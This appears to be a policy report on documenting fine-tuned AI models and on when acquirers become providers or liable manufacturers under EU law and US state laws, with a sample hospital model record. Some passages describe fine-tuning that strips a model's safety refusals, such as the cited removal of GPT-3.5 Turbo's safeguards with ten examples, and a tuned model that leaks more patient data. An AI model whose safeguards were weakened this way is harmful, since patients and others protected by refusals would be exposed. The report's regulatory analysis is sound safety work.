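These figures are rough, because the keyword filter may have missed some cards and the judge was a small model. The share that reports actual safety tests is probably lower. In a shortlist drawn from the same collection, Han and Takahashi mark "Yes" under safety for a model whose card mentions only that its author removed its refusals.

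Safety documentation is more common in broader samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 65% of 100 varied model cards included safety evaluation, though it was often superficial, and Chae and colleagues found safety-specific content for 75% of the most popular models. Those samples include original models from large companies. Many of the fine-tuned versions are probably experiments that hardly anyone uses, so the low figures for them don't show how carefully a hospital or a bank documents a model it relies on.

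Records of the parent model are also incomplete. Hugging Face has an optional field for it, but nobody verifies the entries, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which cites a finding that more than 60% of models have no documented parentage. Some of those are presumably original models with no parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) avoids that problem by using 2,055 cases with a known parent, 94% of them fine-tuned models. The text of the model card, excluding the separate field, named the correct parent in 54.3% of cases.

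Unless the owner of a fine-tuned model names its base model, someone who learns of a flaw in the base model can't easily find the versions that inherited it. *modelDNA* presents a tool that compares models' weights, which keep traces of the base model even after fine-tuning. The tool gives only a probability, though, while the owner could name the base model in a few words.

The AI Act has had little visible effect on these cards. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected theirs in September 2026, just after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Only 1,012 of about two million model cards mentioned the Act in a relevant way. In 955 of these, the owner mostly claimed to comply or assigned responsibility to someone else, usually without explaining how anyone had met the requirements. The researchers acknowledge that companies may keep their compliance documents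 elsewhere, but an acquirer browsing the site won't see those documents there.

### A one-page record for a hospital

The example below uses the Aarau hospital's project to show what a useful record could contain. The parent model, the number of notes, the training method and the physicians' scores come from Burn and colleagues, and all the other details are invented. Switzerland is outside the EU, so the AI Act would not normally apply to the hospital's own use of the model, but the same record would suit a hospital in the EU.

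| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Discharge notes for acute coronary syndrome, version 1.0, 3 March 2026 |
| Parent | Mixtral 8×7B from Mistral AI, with the exact release and a code that identifies the downloaded files |
| Permitted use | Drafting notes that a physician then checks. Staff can't type other requests |
| Training data | 1,920 of the hospital's past notes, after software replaced identifying details |
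| Training settings | QLoRA adapter, rank 16, learning rate 0.0002, three passes, 16 notes per step, random seed 7 |
| Settings in use | System prompt 4, temperature 0.2 |
| Quality (physicians' median score, 9 to 45, over 30 cases of all three kinds) | Original: 28 with instructions only, 32 with four sample notes. Tuned: 33 |
| Harmful requests answered, all categories | Original: 12 of 770. Tuned: 15 of 770 |
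| Harmful requests answered, other patients' data | Original: 1 of 110. Tuned: 9 of 110 |
| Known weaknesses | More willing to discuss other patients. Nobody has tested it on notes in French or Italian |
| Responsible people | A named cardiologist for clinical use, and a named IT manager who can switch the model off |
| Withdraw the model if | A wrong dose gets past a physician's check, a draft contains another patient's details, the model answers more than 3% of harmful requests in a retest, or someone reports a serious flaw in Mixtral |
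| This record is void if | Anyone retrains the model, replaces the parent, changes the prompt or temperature, or uses the model in another department |

The results by category show a problem that the total would have hidden. The overall share of harmful requests answered rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, which could easily be chance, but the share for requests about other patients rose from 0.9% to 8.2%. In response, the hospital has narrowed the permitted use so that staff can't type such requests, and has made any leak a reason to withdraw the model.

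The hospital had to test the original Mixtral itself, because even a complete Model Documentation Form would not have included those test results. It already had most of the other details on the page from setting up the training. Someone who joined the hospital later could use the page to decide whether to retrain the model or switch it off, and the page could serve as evidence if a patient sued.

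### Trade secrets and the burden on small firms

Providers may worry that documentation will expose trade secrets. Schnurr notes that source code, internal documents and even performance figures can be commercially sensitive. The Act offers some protection, since Article 53(1)(b) preserves trade secrets and regulators must keep what they receive confidential.

Schnurr suggests that providers decide how to share information based on its sensitivity. They would publish general facts once for everyone, and share performance figures and test procedures with individual companies under nondisclosure agreements. The most sensitive material, such as security flaws or details of data sourcing, would go to a regulator or a trusted third party that could check it. Article 25(4) doesn't currently provide for sending information to a regulator instead of to the company that needs it.

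For fine-tuning, these channels would meet much of the objection. An acquirer mainly needs to know how often the model failed each kind of test and which settings made it worse, information that would be of little use to a competitor. Training data is more valuable, but a description of the subjects and languages covered would often be enough. Known weaknesses are harder to disclose because they can also help attackers. A host can share them privately with its customers, but the provider of an open-weight model often doesn't know who its acquirers are.

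The burden on suppliers is a stronger objection. Schnurr warns that a supplier with many customers could face a very large number of requests, and that suppliers who find the duty too uncertain might stop serving high-risk fields such as medicine. Schnurr would therefore limit a company's requests to what it needs to meet a specific legal duty, but allow wider requests about components that strongly affect the system's risks. A general-purpose model would often be such a component. The paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are Schnurr's own.

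Chae and colleagues discuss the related criticism that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often cost businesses money without informing anyone. They reply that model documentation is for technically capable readers, and they recommend keeping it short. That reply is convincing for a company like Airbnb but less so for a small clinic with no machine-learning staff. The clinic would need a plain list of weaknesses and tests to run.

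Recital 109 keeps the legal burden on acquirers small, and a page like the hospital's adds little to it. The test results take the most work to produce, but the hospital needs them anyway before physicians start using the model.

Documentation can also mislead, because developers write their own and have reason to present their models favourably. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. An acquirer can more simply compare any scores the provider has published with its own baseline results for the original model. A gap too large for different test settings to explain would be a reason to question the provider before training begins.

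## When does regulation treat the acquirer as the new provider?

Under the EU's AI Act, an acquirer that fine-tunes a general-purpose model hardly ever becomes the provider of that model. It can much more easily become the provider of a high-risk AI system, sometimes without training anything. The Act has separate rules for models, which are sets of weights, and systems, which are the products people use, such as a recruitment tool with a model inside it.

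| | Becoming provider of a general-purpose model | Becoming provider of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant change in the model, indicated by computation above a third of the original training | A new name on the system, a substantial modification or a new high-risk purpose |
| Could a tiny training job be enough? | Very unlikely | Yes |
| Could a change without training be enough? | Only if the original provider had kept the model out of the EU | Yes |
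| What the new provider answers for | The modification | The whole system |
| When the duties start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

### One third of the original computation

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the acquirer becomes that model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens only if the acquirer's modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

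The Commission measures computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For many large language models, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the computation, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because the model performs about two operations per weight to process a token, and training takes about four more to work out the adjustments. A token counts again each time the training passes through it.

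Suppose that a provider trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The original training used

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴. An acquirer that fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens uses

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

which is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

The number of weights is the same in both training runs, so only the number of tokens matters. To be treated as the new provider, the acquirer has to train on a third as many tokens as the original provider did, which in this case is 5 trillion. If a discharge note is 1,500 tokens long, that is more than three billion notes, while the hospital in Aarau had 1,920 for its largest fine-tuning job.

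The guidelines also accept a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the guidelines give a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assume half of it is achieved. At that rate, a machine with eight H100s would finish the 50-million-token job in about an hour and a half, but would need almost 17 years to reach the threshold.

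Estimates may be off by up to 30%, and acquirers needn't count computation spent on testing. For models with systemic risk, the count also includes the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer later throws away. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

### When the acquirer doesn't know the original figure

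Acquirers often can't look up how much computation the original training used, because few large developers disclose it. If an acquirer can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed value:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, a third of the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes that risk;
- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other models, a third of the 10²³ that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

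These values are usually stricter than the real threshold. For the 70-billion-weight model, the fixed value is about 1/63 of the real threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁴, so an acquirer can be closer to becoming a provider when the original provider is secretive. The practical effect is small, because reaching even the lower value would take fine-tuning on about 79 billion tokens, some 1,600 times as many as in the example.

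### Who modifies a hosted model?

The threshold applies only to an acquirer acting on its own behalf. If the original provider, or someone acting for it, develops a model further, the result counts as the same model regardless of how much computation is used, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick.

With hosted fine-tuning, it isn't obvious whether the customer or the provider is modifying the model. The European Commission addresses this only in a footnote, under which regulators must decide case by case and control of the weights "may be" an important factor. An acquirer that downloads a model clearly controls its copy, but a newspaper that trains a comment filter on OpenAI's service never holds the weights, so the modification might count as OpenAI's own.

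The footnote doesn't settle how the rules apply when a cloud company hosts another developer's model. If a customer of Amazon's Bedrock service fine-tunes a model from Meta, the customer supplies the data, Amazon runs the machines, and Meta trained the original. Few customers will use enough computation for the question to matter under the model rules.

### Becoming a provider without fine-tuning

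An acquirer can also become the provider of a model that it hasn't changed. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids anyone to distribute or use its model in the EU, but a company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company is the model's provider under the guidelines. It would presumably be responsible for the whole model, because the rule that limits an acquirer's duties to its own modification would not cover a company that had modified nothing.

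A company that keeps a model in-house may still fall under the rules. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights. A bank that retrained a model on trillions of tokens to assess loan applications could therefore be a provider even if it never sold the model.

### What follows from crossing the threshold

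A new provider must document only its modification. If the provider is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The modified model then counts as having systemic risk too, and the acquirer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

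An acquirer can also push a model into the systemic-risk category. If the original training used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the acquirer adds 2.7 × 10²⁴, the addition passes the one-third threshold and the total passes 10²⁵. If the acquirer adds only 2.2 × 10²⁴, the total still passes 10²⁵, but the addition is less than a third of the original compute, so the acquirer would not normally count as a provider. The guidelines don't address this second case.

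### Why the threshold is so high

The European Commission gives three reasons for expecting a modification of this size to matter. The modification would change the model enough that regulators and companies building on it would need new information. It would probably involve a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright. And if the model has systemic risk, the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

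The Commission made the threshold relative so that acquirers of small and large models would be treated alike. Training on the same text takes ten times as much computation if the model has ten times as many weights, so a fixed threshold would apply first to people who modify large models. But a relative threshold can produce odd results. An acquirer that uses 10²³ FLOP to modify a small model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP becomes a provider, while one that uses the same amount on the far more capable 70-billion-weight model does not.

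The first two reasons are convincing, because computation is a reasonable guide to how much new material went into a model, but it is a poor guide to safety. A company could undo the provider's safety training with far less computation than it would take to become a provider. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten examples. Training the 70-billion-weight model five times over on ten such examples of 200 tokens each would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, one 500-millionth of the threshold.

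The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking. But a much lower one would require documentation from thousands of companies with harmless projects, and someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards would be unlikely to provide it.

The third reason, that the original provider can't foresee the effects of very large modifications, suggests that it can foresee the effects of ordinary ones, including those that remove refusals. On that reading, the provider of a model with systemic risk should cover such fine-tuning in its risk assessment, much as OpenAI did when it used fine-tuning to attack gpt-oss before release. For other general-purpose models, the Act's model rules don't require anyone to check whether fine-tuning has weakened the safeguards.

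### Could a small job still count?

A regulator could argue that an acquirer who removes the refusals from a model that can help with cyberattacks becomes the new provider, however little training it took. The amount of computation is only an indicator. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and removing the refusals might meet it.

The European Commission's own explanations make this argument harder to defend. Its questions and answers on the guidelines state that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training computation, though each case still needs individual assessment. In later answers, the AI Office emphasizes the level of modification and who has operational control, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models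 under AI Act*. An acquirer that used little computation to fine-tune a model would have good reason to be surprised if the AI Office treated it as a provider.

The one-third threshold appears not to have changed in 2026. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carried the July 2025 version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) misdates the guidelines by a year. The amendments that EU lawmakers passed in July 2026 did not change Articles 51 to 55, the Act's main articles on general-purpose models.

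### The test for high-risk systems

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for certain uses in fields such as recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do.

Many acquirers that fine-tune a downloaded model become providers of a system because they build the finished system themselves. If a company builds the model into a tool for ranking job applicants and sells that tool or uses it under its own name, the company is the tool's provider from the start, regardless of how much it fine-tuned the model.

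Article 25(1) deals with systems that somebody else has already put on the market. An acquirer takes over as provider if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The high-risk requirements include accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

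The definition contains no computation threshold. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples could meet it if the resulting recruitment tool were less accurate for women, even though the same fine-tuning would be far too small to make anyone the provider of the model inside the tool. The high-risk test is therefore much better at catching small changes that matter for safety, but it applies only in the fields that the Act lists.

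It is also harder to apply. Schnurr works through hypothetical cases, most about a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool to judge staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings | Probably a substantial modification |
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Unclear |
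| The retailer changes the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings | Unclear, although no code or training data has changed |
| The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |
| Another company builds a tool for ranking applicants on top of a general chat system | The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with no technical change to the chat system |
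| Personnel staff use the company's general assistant to summarise and compare applications | Unclear |

If using a chatbot to summarise job applications were enough to make an employer the provider of a high-risk system, almost any employer with a chatbot could become one. Schnurr thinks such a low threshold could defeat the purpose of grading rules by risk. But a high threshold could exclude influential uses, because a chatbot's written comparison of applicants can shape a hiring decision almost as much as a formal ranking.

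Article 25(1) is even harder to apply to systems that act on their own. An assistant with access to a company's files and email might begin to sort job applicants as part of a broader task, although nobody chose to use it for recruitment. Under Article 25(1), a person who changes a system's purpose can become its provider, but in this case there may be nobody who changed it.

An acquirer that becomes the new provider has to put the whole system through a new conformity assessment. But Schnurr points to the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on product law, under which a company need not repeat tests of anything the modification didn't affect.

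### What the original provider still owes

When an acquirer becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", but it remains responsible for the versions it supplied to everyone else. Under Article 25(2), it must also give the new provider the documentation, warnings and testing access specified in the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

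The Omnibus also lets authorities impose fines for breaches of these duties. For most companies, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out high-risk use. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on classification give it a second reason to do so. Mayer Brown explains that, under the guidelines, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses would be taken to intend them. The system would then be high-risk from the beginning, and the provider would have to meet all the requirements itself.

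A provider of a general chat system can therefore use a clear exclusion to avoid both responsibility for the excluded use and the duty to share information under Article 25(2). That is fair to a company that never wanted its product used for hiring. But an acquirer that ignores the exclusion becomes responsible for the whole system without any right under Article 25(2) to learn where it tends to fail. The documentation that the Act requires for the underlying model may help, although it need not include safety test results.

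### Dates and missing guidance

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components. Before the relevant date, nobody becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1).

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus explains that selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

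Fine-tuning could end this exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) equates a significant change in design with a substantial modification, and recital 177 of the Act supports that reading. A company that bought a recruitment tool in November 2027 could use it for years outside the high-risk rules, then come under all of them by retraining it on new kinds of data. This gives companies a reason not to retrain an old model, even when doing so would make it fairer or more accurate.

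The Commission still has to explain where routine retraining ends and substantial modification begins. In June 2026 Schnurr described guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain as forthcoming, and there is no sign that the Commission has published either since. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and don't count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Another model is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, under which the question is whether a software update creates or increases a risk not foreseen in the original assessment.

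Technical standards are also late. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. A company planning to fine-tune a high-risk system doesn't yet have most of the standards it would use to show that the result complies.

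### A ban that depends on how much the acquirer changed

One new rule already depends partly on how much a system must be modified to cause harm. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification".

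The provider of an image generator would therefore break the ban if it had not taken adequate precautions and users could get such images with simple prompts. If the model could produce them only after an acquirer had heavily retrained it, the original provider would have a good defence. The acquirer would not have that defence, because anyone who fine-tunes a system for this purpose and then releases it is supplying a banned system.

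The difficult case is a small adapter that someone downloads and adds to the model in minutes. This takes very little computation but may give the model a new ability. The Omnibus doesn't define "significant technical modification", so it is unclear whether the original provider should have guarded against such adapters. The lawmakers do say that what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

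### American state laws

California came close to adopting a computation threshold for fine-tuning a year before the EU guidelines. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

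For a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations, California's figure is close to the EU's one third. But that figure was fixed, so for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, the EU threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁶, eleven times as high as California's.

The bill was also clearer than the EU guidelines about fine-tuning below the threshold. It treated the resulting model as a derivative of the original, and would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that its derivatives did not cause catastrophic harm. For an open-weight model, that duty would have covered versions made by people with no connection to the developer. The guidelines only imply a similar duty, and only for models with systemic risk.

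California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no separate threshold for acquirers. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. However, a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computation itself, so the law does not cover an acquirer that adds a small amount of training to somebody else's frontier model. A frontier developer that substantially modifies its own model must publish a new transparency report when it deploys the modified version.

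New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs) if the computation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, is closer to the EU's high-risk test. It covers systems that play a large part in important decisions, such as hiring or lending. A company that deliberately changes such a system becomes a developer if the change creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The amount of computation doesn't matter, so a bank that fine-tuned a lending tool on a few thousand past decisions could qualify. Legislators have since postponed the law, and a company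 should check the current text before relying on that definition.

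## Who is liable when a fine-tuned model causes harm?

A regulator can fine a company whose fine-tuned model breaks safety rules, but the fine goes to the state. An injured patient has to sue or settle to get money, and liability law determines who pays. That may not be the company the regulator would hold responsible. For example, fine-tuning a model on a few thousand discharge notes won't make a hospital its provider under the AI Act, but the hospital may still have to compensate a patient if a faulty note from the model leads to the wrong treatment.

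The EU's main rules on compensation will change when *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the old law still governs earlier products. Older summaries give a different start date because a correction in May 2026 moved it forward by a day. Under the new directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

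### What the new directive covers

The European Union directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or over the internet. Its recitals, which explain the articles, add that the provider of an AI system under the AI Act is its manufacturer. Information is not a product, and neither is "mere source code". The directive doesn't mention model weights, but they differ from source code. Once a company builds them into a system, they fit the definition of a component, which includes intangible items. A court would therefore probably treat a downloaded model as a component, but no court has yet applied the directive.

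A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning. Under recital 31, a list of warnings can't make an otherwise unsafe product safe.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination are not enough by themselves. A patient who received the wrong drug because of a tuned model could use the directive. A patient whose details the model leaked would need data protection law, and a job applicant whom a recruitment tool rejected because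 of her sex would need discrimination law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives an example in which JPMorgan leaves the losses of its AI agent with the client. The client couldn't recover those losses under the directive, because they are purely financial.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims based on fault in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while centre-right members replied that Europe needed less regulation. For now, claims that a company was careless depend on each country's own law.

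### Who counts as the manufacturer

A company that develops a product is its manufacturer, even if it develops the product only for its own use. A hospital that builds a note-writing tool around a downloaded model therefore becomes the tool's manufacturer once it puts the tool into service. Recital 26 suggests that this would be true even if the hospital were publicly funded. The hospital is also liable for defects in the components it chose to build in, including the model.

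Under Article 8(1), the model's provider is liable as the manufacturer of a component if the model was defective and made the finished product defective too. It can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it.

An acquirer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying somebody else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Courts first look to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial". If safety law sets no threshold, Article 4(18) of the European Union directive requires both of the following:

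- the modification changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee;
- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

The amount of computation doesn't matter here, so ten training examples that remove a model's refusals could be enough. Oddly, though, the first condition means that the more thoroughly a provider anticipates fine-tuning, the less likely an acquirer is to become a manufacturer in this way. For example, OpenAI studied harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release, which makes it harder to argue that such a change was unforeseen. An acquirer would still be a manufacturer if it built the finished product or sold it under its own name.

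The directive treats a substantially modified product as new. Mistral AI released Mixtral years before the directive took effect, so the old law covers that release, but the directive can cover a company that substantially modifies Mixtral and sells the result in 2027. The modification also restarts the ten-year limit on claims, which normally runs from the date the product entered the market. Within that limit, the injured person has three years to sue from the date they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

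If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue whoever imported the product or acts as the manufacturer's authorised representative. This matters for the many products built on American and Chinese models. If no liable company in the EU can be found, the injured person can ask a distributor to identify one or to name its own supplier, and the distributor is liable if it does neither within a month of the request.

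### Is fine-tuning outside the provider's control?

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product entered the market. This defence seems ideal for a provider whose model became unsafe only after an acquirer trained it. The most obvious evidence would be tests of the original weights.

Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes a modification itself, authorises or consents to someone else making one, or can still supply software updates. How a provider lets customers fine-tune its model may therefore determine whether the provider can use the defence.

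| How the fine-tuning happens | Is it within the provider's control? |
|---|---|
| The provider trains the model on its own service | Almost certainly, because the provider carries out the modification and keeps the weights |
| The provider's engineers help an acquirer train a downloaded model | Probably, because the provider agrees to a particular change |
| The acquirer trains a downloaded model under a licence that allows modification | Unclear |
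| The acquirer trains a downloaded model in a way that its licence forbids | Probably not, unless the provider's ability to supply updates is enough |

The case for holding the provider liable is clearest in hosted fine-tuning. Because the provider runs the training, it can't easily claim that the model was changed outside its control, even if the customer chose every example. It would have to rely on another defence or recover any damages from the customer afterwards.

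For downloaded models, the wording of the directive favours the injured person. A licence that explicitly allows fine-tuning, such as GLM-5.3's, appears to authorise modification, and the developer's ability to publish updated weights might count as an ability to supply updates. On that reading, almost any commercial provider of open weights would remain responsible for what other people did to its model.

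The provider can reasonably reply that it didn't consent to the modification. Under Recital 18 of the European Union directive, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone adding a component merely by making this technically possible or failing to prohibit it. The recital covers added components rather than changes to a product, but a court could apply the same reasoning to weights and distinguish a general copyright permission from consent to a particular modification. Updated weights also do little for an existing tuned model unless its owner repeats the training.

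This second reading seems more sensible because it links liability to changes the provider can influence. But it is far from certain, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide. A provider that publishes a fine-tuning guide, recommends settings and advertises the result as a feature would have a weaker case than one that only publishes the weights.

### Could weak safeguards be the defect?

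An injured person could avoid the question of control by arguing that the model was defective from the start. The argument would be that the public is entitled to expect safeguards that survive ordinary fine-tuning if the provider knows that customers will fine-tune its model and that even harmless data can weaken its safeguards. Recital 32 offers some support, because it would hold manufacturers liable for products they design with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

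A provider could reply that the public can't reasonably expect fully durable safeguards, because nobody knows how to make them. That reply is convincing when someone deliberately strips out a model's refusals, but less so when a school or clinic loses them by accident and the provider could have reduced the loss, for example by adding safety examples to the training data of a hosted model.

The directive also has a defence for defects that the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed. It would be of little use here, because researchers have been publishing evidence of the problem for three years. The defence does not cover a defect that could be discovered but not fixed.

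Acquirers have their own defence, but it suits physical products much better than neural networks. Someone who becomes a manufacturer only by modifying a product isn't liable if the defect relates to a part that the modification didn't affect. A mechanic who changes a car's brakes can use this defence if the steering is defective. Fine-tuning seldom leaves a clearly separate part unaffected. An acquirer would probably have to show that the original model made the same mistake just as often, and persuade the court that this was close enough to showing an unaffected part.

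### Which open-source developers are exempt?

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a small medical model for other researchers would probably be exempt. If a company then built that model into a product, the company, not the university, would be liable for the model's defects.

Article 4(7) of the European Union directive covers products that companies supply free of charge in the course of business, so giving a model away doesn't by itself make the activity non-commercial. Mistral AI, for example, publishes weights and also sells access to models, so a claimant could argue that a free release is part of its business. A developer could point to recital 14, under which posting open-source software in a public repository is not commercial supply unless it happens in the course of a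 commercial activity. But the recital doesn't define when a company's free release becomes commercial.

The AI Act's open-source exemption has different conditions from the directive's, so a company might not have to give acquirers documentation under the Act but still have to compensate an injured person under the directive.

### Evidence and shared liability

Patients rarely know why a model made a mistake. Article 9 therefore requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant presents a plausible case. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, but they can require a company to compile evidence in a form others can understand. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

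A court must also presume a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a patient win compensation, even though the Act's fines don't go to her. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the system works. The company can still rebut any of these presumptions.

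A patient has good reason to sue both the hospital and the model's provider. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so if she sues only the hospital, her access to the provider's test results depends on national law. Suing both also protects her if one can't pay. Under Article 12, companies responsible for the same damage are *jointly and severally* liable, so she can recover the full amount from either. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law.

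The European Union directive makes one exception for small software suppliers. A manufacturer can agree in its contract not to reclaim money from a small company whose defective software it used. This could protect a start-up that sells specialist adapters, but it doesn't reduce what the patient can claim from the start-up.

### Are member states ready?

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by an international law firm, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

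Some countries have made progress since. The German parliament passed its new product liability law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria had finished consulting on a draft by 12 November, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

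The delay matters because an EU directive generally doesn't give one private party rights against another until a country adopts it into national law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Where that isn't enough, a patient in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on older product rules or seek compensation from the state for its delay.

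National laws will also differ a little, although the directive is meant to prevent this. Reed Smith reports that Finland won't allow the defence based on the limits of scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording on when a claimant's difficulties justify a presumption. The directive doesn't expressly permit this, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

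### Negligence, design and warnings in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary by the American Law Institute, but it doesn't bind them. Whether software counts as a product is still unsettled. Someone injured by a fine-tuned model would probably bring several claims at once.

A negligence claim requires proof that a company failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. A hospital that fine-tuned a model and used it without retesting it could look careless, given published evidence that training can change a model's behaviour. A provider could also look careless if it knew of a serious weakness and did not tell any acquirers.

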